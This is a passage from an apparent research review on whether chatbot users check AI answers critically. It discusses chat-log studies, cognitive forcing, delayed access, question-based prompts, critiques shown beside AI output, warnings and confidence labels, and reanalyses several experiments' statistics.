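The logs also cover different people and different years. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It found that WildChat's users behaved like Copilot's most frequent users, and that many WildChat "conversations" were automated requests built from a template. Frequent users are probably more engaged than average, but a program that sends thousands of translation requests never questions an answer, so it is unclear whether analyses that rely on WildChat overstate or understate engagement.

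The age of the models could also matter. Part of WildChat dates from 2023, when chatbots made many more mistakes, while the Claude conversations are from 2026. Better answers should give users fewer reasons to object or ask for another attempt, yet users look more active in the newer data. This suggests that the differences in how the studies count user activity outweigh any effect of better models, although Claude may also attract people with more demanding work.

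Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 Copilot users over six months in 2024 and found that their habits hardly changed. The users' messages became 6% to 10% more complex, as measured by sentence length, while differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large and were present almost from the start. Sentence length doesn't measure how critically people treat answers, but these results give little reason to expect that practice alone will make passive users more critical.

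### How accurate are the labels?

All of these figures depend on an AI model's judgement, with little human validation. Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on 10 WildChat conversations. The model initially agreed with the researchers 56% of the time, so they rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all 10. This shows only that the instructions fit those examples. Even a perfect score on 10 new conversations would be compatible with an accuracy of about 75%. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking any labels on the Claude conversations.

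Anthropic describes a manual review of 200 chats that its filter had excluded. The review supports the filter but doesn't show how well the model recognised the 11 behaviours. Biswas and Lin had one person review 400 messages that their model had labelled as checks or objections. The reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, so removing the wrongly labelled messages would lower the 28.7% figure to roughly 26%. Nobody looked for checks that the model had missed, and counting those would raise the figure again.

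Chen and colleagues did the most thorough check of an AI model's labels, but it raises a problem with their main result. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 96% of 300 messages it had labelled constructive, but also judged 38 of 300 messages with other labels to be constructive. Half of the messages in this check carried the constructive label, compared with only 5% in the full logs. If the model missed constructive messages at the same rate in the full logs, it would miss more of them than it identified.

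The model missed 28 of the 210 messages it had labelled active or passive, and 10 of the 90 in which it had seen no engagement. If the reviewed messages were typical of their labels, the true share of constructive messages would be about

0.049 × 0.96 + 0.270 × 0.13 + 0.681 × 0.11 ≈ 16%.

That 16% is about three times the published 4.9%. If 16% of messages were constructive and each message were independent of the others, about half of the conversations would contain a constructive message, instead of 17%. The reviewed messages may have been unusually hard to classify, so 16% can't reliably replace the published figure. But 4.9% is more likely to be too low than too high, and comparing coding with writing is safer than relying on either percentage.

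Another difficulty is that Anthropic, which sells Claude, benefits if people see its users as thoughtful partners. It did publish the less welcome result about artifacts, and Shao and colleagues state that their conclusions are independent. But other researchers can't reread the conversations and try different definitions, as they can with WildChat. Researchers currently have to choose between private chats from ordinary users and public chats from unusual users.

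### Checks that leave no trace

Chat logs, however well labelled, don't record what users do outside the chat. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verify a chatbot's answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never do and 14 said they always do. The most common methods included searching online and seeing what other internet users had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was, which a log would record, was among the least common. If these reports are roughly right, most checking doesn't appear in chat logs.

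People may, however, report more checking than they do. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports an experiment that recorded whether people used the references several chatbots attached to their answers. On ChatGPT, where use was highest, people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. They often agreed with an answer without opening any of its sources.

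## Experiments that delay or restrict the AI until the user has thought

If people often ignore a source that is one click away, giving them more sources may not help much. Another approach is to change when they get the AI's answer. Someone who has already formed a view can compare it with the answer, and a mismatch could prompt them to look more closely.

Suppose the chatbot is wrong about the landlord's duty, and Ruth has to write down what she expects before she can read its reply. If she writes that she probably owes the rent because she signed the lease, the reply contradicts her, and she may wonder which of them is right. If she writes that no landlord can charge for a flat he could let to someone else, the reply agrees with her. Her prediction can therefore expose the AI's mistake only if she has not made the same one. Even then, she has to decide what to believe, and many students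 in the experiment by Jones and colleagues gave up a correct answer when the AI argued against it.

### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing, a term used in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), here means making users complete a reasoning step before they see or accept the AI's output. The method is older than today's chatbots. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind, and the 2021 paper applied the idea to AI advice.

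In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation. In the forcing versions, people either had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

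The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's mistake | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | 51% | 27% | 26% |

Wrong suggestions had lowered people's accuracy, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. But over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This estimate is rough, but if it is right, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about a fifth of the time.

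Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing versions. Only one version required people to commit to their own answer, so the experiment doesn't show that the benefit came from having a prior view, and a pause may have been enough.

Average user ratings differed only slightly between the versions with and without cognitive forcing, although the experiment is also known for showing that users dislike forcing. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64). Their wish to use the system frequently was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong.

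Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate at which these people made the best possible replacement from 2% to 11%, but the rate for everyone else rose only from 3% to 6%. Both groups got much better at the easier step of picking the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% for those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9% to 26% for the rest. People who enjoy effortful thinking liked the forcing versions less than the ordinary ones, while everyone else rated the two about equally.

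Forcing users to think doesn't always work, even for serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The methods were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Confidence in the subject may matter too. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes another experiment, in which people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason about the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If Omar had to write down his view of the lease before seeing the chatbot's, he might write "no idea" and then have nothing to compare the reply with.

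### When suggestions arrive before ideas

The meal task offered a short list of options, but when people write, an early suggestion can also influence which ideas they consider. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied this in *Reactive Writers* (2026) with an assistant that suggests how to continue a text whenever the writer pauses for about two seconds. People used it to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. The researchers made the assistant either positive or critical about social media so that its influence would be easier to see.

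The researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after they finished writing, while replaying the session on screen. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from a similar earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI.

For the people interviewed, evaluating suggestions had become a central part of writing. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers often asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, rather than what they thought about social media.

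The writers judged the suggestions and rejected some of them, so this is not passive use. But it is easy to agree with a suggestion. One participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Even rejected suggestions could set the topic, because some people argued against them. Participants nevertheless felt in control, since they could always delete or change the text.

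In the recorded sessions, people accepted about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only 7.5% sooner than people without it (in about 249 seconds instead of 269). Suggestions were visible for about 110 seconds per session. If the people writing alone had received suggestions at every pause, the suggestions would have been visible for only 72 seconds. Bhat and colleagues infer that people spent at least the extra 40 seconds or so evaluating suggestions.

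People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying. Because participants didn't choose their assistant, this difference is better evidence of influence than a match between suggested and written topics. A match alone would be weak evidence, because an assistant that continues someone's text tends to suggest topics the writer has already raised.

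A chatbot normally waits for a question, so its users have more opportunity to think first. But they can give it up by pasting in an assignment before they have an opinion about it.

### Unlocking the chatbot with an argument

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that writes for people only after they have begun their own argument. The 398 participants each wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of two sources in favour and two against. One group had no AI, and another had a standard chatbot that would write text on request from the start.

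In the group that used the new design, Engage-to-Unlock, the chatbot began in a teaching mode, in which it helped people develop and evaluate their ideas but would not write the essay. An AI model checked the draft for a position and at least one argument supporting it. Each counted for 50% on a progress indicator, or 25% if it was incomplete. Of the 107 people in the group, 98 reached 100%, which allowed them to switch to the standard mode.

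A fourth group tested whether waiting alone would have the same effect. Its members also began in the teaching mode, but each was matched with an Engage-to-Unlock participant and got the standard mode after the time that participant had taken to unlock it, regardless of what the member had written. Of the 60 people for whom the standard mode opened, 38 had not yet met the Engage-to-Unlock requirement, and 16 of those still had a blank page.

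Afterwards, everyone evaluated, without AI help, eight short AI-generated passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it did not support. The last row of the table, worked out from the published results, shows how many of these four passages people recognised as flawed.

| | No AI | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
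| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Prompts sent | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent evaluating | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages recognised | 45% | 49% | 49% | 53% |

Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size called *d*. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Compared with users of the standard chatbot, Engage-to-Unlock users spent longer writing (*d* of about 0.36), sent more prompts (*d* of nearly 0.9) and evaluated the passages faster (*d* = 0.48). Compared with the time-matched group, they spent about the same time writing, sent more prompts (*d* = 0.39) and evaluated the passages faster (*d* = 0.30).

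Faster evaluation did not come with better error detection. People in every group missed about half of the flawed passages, and the Engage-to-Unlock group did not differ significantly from the two other chatbot groups. When Engage-to-Unlock users noticed a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for users of the standard chatbot. But of all flawed passages, Engage-to-Unlock users noticed and correctly classified 44% and standard chatbot users 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

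Su and colleagues also report that Engage-to-Unlock users had the highest accuracy per minute. This measure heavily favors speed. Half of the passages were sound, so a person who guessed at random and finished in one minute would average about 50 percentage points per minute, while careful readers in this experiment scored around 3 or 4.

Su and colleagues suggest that people who think about the sources while writing need less time to evaluate claims about them later. If so, the people who wrote without AI should also have been fast, since they had to do all the thinking themselves. But they took 21.0 minutes, almost as long as users of the standard chatbot, and recognised no more of the flaws. The teaching mode may have helped people understand the sources. Engage-to-Unlock users may also have hurried through the evaluation after a long writing task, since they and the standard chatbot's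 users took almost the same total time.

The standard chatbot had no teaching mode, so comparing it with Engage-to-Unlock tests the teaching mode and the unlocking rule together. The teaching mode may have mattered more, because Engage-to-Unlock users sent 81% of their prompts in it, and only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the standard mode sent a prompt in that mode. A chatbot that guides people through a task presumably gets more replies than one that writes the paragraph for them, so the extra prompts don't necessarily show deeper thought.

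Comparing Engage-to-Unlock with the time-matched group avoids this problem because both groups had the teaching mode. But the researchers recruited the time-matched group later, instead of assigning people to all four groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. A faulty timer also kept the standard mode closed for 14 of the 94 people in the time-matched group. It is therefore uncertain whether making people earn access is better than making them wait.

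Engage-to-Unlock users reported more effort than users of the standard chatbot (5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5), but the extra effort did not seem to bother them much. They did not report significantly more frustration, and they found the AI no more disruptive. However, their essays included fewer counterarguments. The rule required users to give a position and a reason, which they could do without considering the other side.

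### The best moment depends on the time available

A delay also takes time, which people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were on a city council. A company that had polluted the water offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, then wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

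They had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could ask a chatbot questions about the documents during the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts.

| Average essay score | AI in the first third | AI throughout | AI in the last third | No AI |
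|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people did significantly better if they had the AI from the start than if they got it only at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal is statistically clear overall, but no two groups with 30 minutes differed significantly from each other. The combined gap between the two groups that had AI from the start and the other two is about 1.2 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.4. That makes a real difference more plausible, although Zhi and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

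Among people given 30 minutes, one group had the AI for the first 10 minutes and another for the last 10, so both had 20 minutes without it. After losing access, the first group apparently made little use of the remaining time to develop their own arguments. Compared with people who had only 10 minutes in total, they wrote 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot had not given them. For the group that had the AI last, the increase was 1.80.

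The AI's arguments did not make up for this. When the chatbot was available throughout the 30 minutes, it gave people an average of 6.7 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.4. These people also remembered less of the documents than people without AI and were worse at judging which documents were trustworthy (34% correct versus 44%).

Late access had an advantage over no access. With 30 minutes, both groups wrote about five valid arguments, but those who got the AI at the end were less one-sided. Their numbers of arguments for and against the offer differed by an average of 3.4, compared with 4.4 without AI. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of about two arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One had already made his decision and written his essay when he asked the chatbot for the pros and cons. Forming a view first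 can thus make people one-sided, and a chatbot can help correct this.

The chatbot represented the documents accurately as far as Zhi and colleagues could tell, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who think first are better at catching an AI's mistakes.

### Questions about an AI's plan

Cognitive forcing can also come after the AI has produced something but before the user accepts it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI tools that show a plan of the steps they will take. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

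One group of participants had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. A second had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who considered what-if questions accepted it most often. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the summary that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than the evidence supports. Answering both kinds of question was more mentally demanding than looking for assumptions alone and did not significantly improve accuracy.

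A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the simple averages. People who looked for assumptions judged the AI's work most accurately in the averages, but in the adjusted analysis their odds of judging it accurately were less than half those of the control group. People were also less accurate on the faulty plans in the averages but more accurate on them in the adjusted analysis. Both reversals would occur if the researchers had accidentally swapped accurate and inaccurate answers in the adjusted analysis. If they did, the assumptions question helped. Otherwise it may have done harm, so the experiment only weakly supports either conclusion.

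Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they worked, and these interviews show how such a question could help. One participant was unsure how to begin checking a draft. A question about assumptions gave this person something specific to look for, and they noticed that a step in the plan relied on information missing from the source material.

### Do people learn to click through?

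All of these experiments lasted a single session. With repeated use, people may start answering questions meant to make them think without giving them much thought. De Jong compares this to warning fatigue, in which people automatically dismiss a computer's security warnings after seeing too many of them. He also worries that people who think critically only when software prompts them may never learn to do it on their own.

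People can quickly start to skip steps. In the co-writing interviews, two participants said they read the first few suggestions completely, but accepted later ones without reading to the end once they trusted the assistant. They had become used to good suggestions rather than to a forcing question, but a user who answers the same question every day and never finds an error has a similar reason to stop reading.

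Some evidence points the other way. People who had to examine one assumption in an AI's plan examined more than one on average, although the experiment included only five tasks. *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) describes a tool that asks actors questions instead of writing for them. After losing access to it, the actors rated their tendency to remember its style of questioning or ask themselves similar questions at 4.87 out of 7. This rating is self-reported and only slightly above the middle of the scale.

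A requirement to write something, as in Engage-to-Unlock, is harder to click through than a button. But after unlocking a chatbot fifty times, a user will know that one opinion and one reason are enough. The software can't detect whether she has thought about either or got both from another chatbot.

Even if forcing never lost its effect, using it for every answer would be expensive. In the meal experiment, it reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed by 16 percentage points. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, it would take

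1 / (0.02 × 0.16) ≈ 310

forced pauses to prevent one mistake. At 30 seconds each, that is about 2.6 hours of waiting. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, it takes 25 pauses, or about 12 minutes. Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals may tolerate such friction when the stakes are high, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. Workplaces that reward speed discourage it too, and de Jong points out that they can switch to a competing tool without the delay.

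Buçinca and colleagues suggest using cognitive forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might keep the questions from becoming routine. But the software would have to predict when its answer is likely to be wrong, or when the user is likely to accept it too easily. It would also have to judge how competent the user is. An expert may resent having to prove that she has thought about a problem in her own field.

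To test whether the effect lasts, researchers could have one group use a forcing feature at work for several months while a comparison group uses the same AI without it. They would plant a few harmless errors in the first and last weeks. If the group with the feature catches more errors at first but not at the end, people have probably learned to click through it without thinking. Removing the feature for some of them in the last week would show whether they had learned to ask the questions themselves.

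## Experiments that change what the chatbot says or shows

Cognitive forcing makes people wait or work before they get an answer. A milder approach delivers the reply at the usual time but changes its content. The chatbot can ask a question instead of stating a conclusion, add a critique of its own suggestion, or show how reliable its answer is. These changes bother users less than a locked chat window does, but users can also ignore them.

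### Questions in place of answers

In an early test of this idea, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically valid. Some participants had no help, some received an AI's verdict with an explanation, and some received the relevant information as a question. Those who got questions recognised flawed statements better than either other group.

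One statement in an experiment described in Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!* blamed violent video games for aggression because a player had stabbed another after losing a game. Half of the participants accepted this reasoning when the AI presented it as a statement, but 70% spotted the mistake when the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive. The magazine probably picked a striking example, so the average effect may well be smaller.

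That question is also a strong hint, because it points to the flaw. The AI could give such hints because it was always right. Anyone who followed its verdicts would have made no mistakes, so the people who got explanations must have lost points by trusting the AI too little. The experiment therefore doesn't show that questions protect people from an AI that is wrong. The reported gain was also only for flawed statements. A question that made people suspicious of every argument would produce the same gain, but it would also lead them to reject valid arguments.

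An AI that is wrong can ask misleading questions. If the chatbot in the lease example wrongly assumes that the landlord has to look for a new tenant, it might ask Omar how long he thinks that will take. He would think hard about his answer without questioning whether the landlord has to look at all. Asking which state he lives in would be safer, because that question doesn't depend on the chatbot being right about the law.

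MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that participants who were asked questions also wanted more information before making up their minds. This is promising, although people who want to check a claim may not do so. In everyday chats, a chatbot's questions were associated with slightly less constructive engagement, but MIT Media Lab also links questioning to better performance afterwards without AI.

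Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, used hints instead of questions, an idea borrowed from television cliffhangers. After explaining a topic, the chatbot said that one kind of person would be in favour "for one reason or another" and another kind would be against it "for a certain reason". It gave neither reason unless the user asked. The analysis covered 282 people in Japan, who each wrote their opinions on three debate topics, such as a carbon tax or charging for ambulances.

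With the hints, people spent an average of 680 seconds on each topic, compared with 567 seconds with a plain chatbot. They asked 4.3 questions instead of 3.6, and their opinions were about 13% longer. The opinions covered 47.0% of the perspectives the research team had listed for each topic, compared with 42.1%. Since the lists had about five entries, the difference is roughly one additional perspective in every four opinions.

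A third version of the chatbot stated both sides' reasons in one line each. The difference from the plain chatbot was not statistically significant, so Yamamoto concludes that these summaries, unlike the hints, did not broaden people's opinions. But people who got the summaries covered 47.1% of the perspectives, as many as those who got the hints, and took only 532 seconds. The hints may mainly have made people ask for information that the summaries gave them at once. A fourth version let people click links to the missing reasons. They asked the most questions (5.0 per topic) but did not cover significantly more perspectives than users of the plain chatbot.

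*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a tool in which an AI model maps the argument of the user's own essay and looks for steps that don't follow. One version of the tool marks these steps in red and explains them. In the other, a chatbot asks about them one at a time ("how does Y actually support X?") and adds a reminder to the text only after the user has identified the problem.

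So far, seven people have tried the tool, four of them with the chatbot. One said it "let me think for myself instead of just writing it for me", and another complained that it had asked about something the next few sentences answered. The AI model correctly judged whether one statement follows from another in 87 of 100 test pairs, so it will probably miss some flaws and question some sound arguments. A writer who trusts it might then change a paragraph that was fine. Hugenroth and colleagues plan to compare the tool with an ordinary chatbot but have not yet done so.

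Experts may need such questions less. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) showed six spine specialists a program that predicts how well back pain treatments will work and displays questions beside the predictions. The questions included whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant, and when and where on the spine an earlier operation had taken place.

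The specialists said the questions would not help them reflect much, because they either considered these factors anyway or thought them unimportant. They saw some use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, and for beginners who don't know how the program works. For example, an operation from 20 years ago can strongly affect the program's prediction even if it hardly matters any more. The division-of-labour explanation predicts this difference between experts and beginners, though six interviews are weak evidence.

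### Critiques beside the output

A chatbot can also answer as usual and put an objection next to its answer. Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, argued for AI that acts as a provocateur as well as an assistant. He and other researchers at Microsoft have since studied "provocations", short texts that criticise an AI's suggestion or propose an alternative. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) presents them as a more nuanced successor to the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes", but says they are the wrong tool for clear errors, which software should help people find and fix.

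Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested provocations, which are critiques of an AI's suggestions, with 24 people, most of them experienced spreadsheet users. Participants used a table to shortlist either charities applying for grants or films for a family bad-movie night. An AI suggested criteria for ranking the entries. Half of the participants also saw a critique of each criterion in a yellow box, for instance that a more detailed grant proposal does not guarantee success.

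Drosos and colleagues conclude from what people said during the task and in interviews that provocations can induce critical thinking, but the measurements are less clear. People given provocations voiced reflections more often than those without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much reflection they reported in questionnaires or how much they trusted the system.

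People who saw provocations also produced more varied shortlists. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median similarity between two people's lists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them for charities, and 0.55 and 0.77 for films. With only six people per group and task, the difference could be due to chance. Variety is useful if the worry is that AI makes everyone's work alike, but it doesn't show that people chose better, because picking charities at random would also produce very varied lists.

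Drosos and colleagues told participants that there was no correct shortlist, so the researchers could not score the decisions. To score them, the researchers could include a few criteria that clearly work against the stated goal and see whether people drop them. They would also have to count how many sensible criteria people drop. Every criterion in the experiment had a critique, so people could not tell which ones were bad from the presence of a yellow critique box.

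Fischer and colleagues argue that researchers pay too much attention to whether people reach the right decision and should also ask how they got there. They propose a questionnaire in which people rate, for example, whether the system helped them compare options. This makes sense for choosing between charities, where the process may be all that researchers can assess. But when a question has a right answer, a person can compare the options, feel well informed and still choose the wrong one. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) had already warned against relying on people's own ratings of AI aids.

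Serban von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) think provocations work better when they draw on knowledge of the subject. Their paper, *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, describes two tools, tested with 13 and 12 people. One discusses paintings and might ask whether your interpretation changes if you know the artist worked during a revolution. The other helps software developers plan for privacy risks, for example by asking how a feature could encourage users to review their sharing settings.

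Some people found the questions engaging, while others were mildly frustrated because they wanted an authoritative answer. The researchers suspect that a plain "Why?" would have prompted less reflection, but they did not test this. They also noticed that experts sometimes found the provocations condescending, while beginners sometimes treated the tools as authorities. The beginners' reaction is a problem for the whole approach because critiques are also AI output, and a beginner who drops a good idea because the AI objected to it is still deferring to the AI.

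### How a useful warning can lower accuracy

Other designs leave the answer unchanged and add a signal of how much to trust it. *When Should I Trust This?* cites a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Whether such a signal helps depends on both effects.

Suppose that people follow 93% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, roughly as in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and that a warning reduces these rates to 85% and 60%. The warning seems to work well, since it reduces the following of wrong answers more than right ones, widening the gap between the two rates from 13 to 25 points.

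Whether people end up right more often depends on the AI. If it is right with probability *p*, and a share *q* of the people who reject a wrong answer find the right one, then

accuracy = *p* × (follow rate for right answers) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − follow rate for wrong answers) × *q*.

Every column of results assumes that people who reject a right answer end up wrong. The first three also assume that everyone who rejects a wrong answer finds the right one (*q* = 1), as on a yes-or-no question. The last assumes that only half do.

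| How often the AI is right | Accuracy without the warning | Accuracy with the warning | Change | Change if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.5% | 62.5% | +6.0 points | +1.0 points |
| 80% | 78.4% | 76.0% | −2.4 points | −4.4 points |
| 95% | 89.4% | 82.8% | −6.6 points | −7.1 points |

Even under the favourable assumption, the warning improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 71% of the time. If half of the people who reject a wrong answer find the right one, the limit is about 56%. When the AI is right 95% of the time, then for every 100 answers, the warning stops people from following one of the five wrong ones but makes them reject 7.6 more of the 95 right ones.

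This warning would look like a success in a study that reported only how often people followed wrong answers. It might also look like one in a study that measured accuracy with an AI that was wrong half the time, as many experiments with planted errors do. Such a high error rate makes almost anything that leads people to reject more answers look better than it would with a good chatbot. In practice, how often people follow the AI's answers would probably change with its reliability too.

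The warning could still be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. In the 95% case, following a wrong answer would have to do more than 7.6 times as much harm, which is plausible for the dose of a drug. The warning also does less harm if people who doubt an answer look it up instead of guessing. If looking it up always shows whether the answer is right, then for every 100 answers the warning prevents one mistake, causes none, and leads to 8.6 more lookups. At five minutes per lookup, that is 43 minutes per mistake prevented.

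### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports both follow rates, so the same test can be applied to its results. In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult two-option questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was wrong on half of them. Theta gave a one-sentence answer, either alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

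The last column estimates how people would do if the AI were right 95% of the time and they followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.

| Theta's reply | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if the AI were right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 75.2% |
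| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 77.1% |

When Theta gave only the answer, people followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, explanations increased reliance on right answers by 11.0 points and on wrong answers by 4.6, so people with explanations were right slightly more often. Kim and colleagues emphasise the increased reliance on wrong answers, but with a reliable AI the advantage of explanations would be much larger. Sources did better in the experiment because with them people followed right answers more often and wrong ones less often. Yet with an AI that is right 95% of the time, explanations alone would beat sources alone, and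 both together would be best.

People clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. If sources changed decisions only for people who clicked, the ten-point drop in following wrong answers means that clicking turned about 36 in 100 of those people away from the mistake. The links led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Sources would probably help less where websites repeat the chatbot's mistake, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

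Participants could also write down a question they would like to ask Theta next, and did so about two thirds of the time after an answer without explanation or sources. When the reply had both, the share fell to 12.7% for right answers and 25.6% for wrong ones. So more complete replies made people less curious but also more selective, as they wrote questions about twice as often when the answer was wrong. Theta never replied to these questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking them would have helped.

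Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could highlight contradictions. In this experiment, contradictions appeared only in explanations of wrong answers. But right answers can have contradictory explanations too, and three questions are too few to rule out that people doubted these answers for other reasons.

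An explanation may help more if it addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people's skills improved more when the AI contrasted its reasoning with a likely human answer than when it only explained its own, and their accuracy did not suffer. For Ruth, such an explanation might start with the likely assumption that signing a lease makes her liable for the full term. This would help her understand a correct answer, but it could also make her less likely to question the answer if it were wrong.

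### Confidence labels

Researchers can also have the chatbot show how sure it is. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 people each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about a physics problem, the dose of a blood pressure drug or how to care for a houseplant. Some of the answers were badly wrong, such as the advice to water a snake plant every day. Many participants also saw a confidence signal, given as a label ("high" or "low"), a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. For the houseplant, the sentence either mentioned that plant experts agree or suggested double-checking because few sources gave the same instructions.

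The researchers assigned high or low confidence to answers regardless of whether they were right. When people rated the answers' accuracy on a five-point scale, high-confidence answers averaged 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. Low confidence and actual mistakes therefore each lowered ratings by only about 0.15 points.

The signal had about the same effect on ratings of right and wrong answers, so it did not make people better at examining the answer itself. It can help only if the chatbot gives low confidence mainly to wrong answers. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would double, from about 0.15 to 0.30, if the chatbot always did this, and would disappear if it always did the opposite.

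After learning whether the answer was right, people trusted the chatbot about equally whichever type of confidence signal they had seen. This doesn't count much against the signals, which are meant for people who don't yet know whether an answer is right. A more serious limitation is that participants only rated the answers and did not have to decide whether to water the plant or take the pills.

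Accurate confidence labels could avoid most of the mistakes that a general warning causes. Suppose a chatbot that is right 95% of the time marks 8 of every 100 answers as doubtful, and 4 of these 8 are wrong. If the label, like the warning in the earlier example, makes people 20 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong answer and 8 points less likely to follow a right one, it prevents 0.8 mistakes per 100 answers and causes about 0.3. The general warning prevented 1 and caused 7.6.

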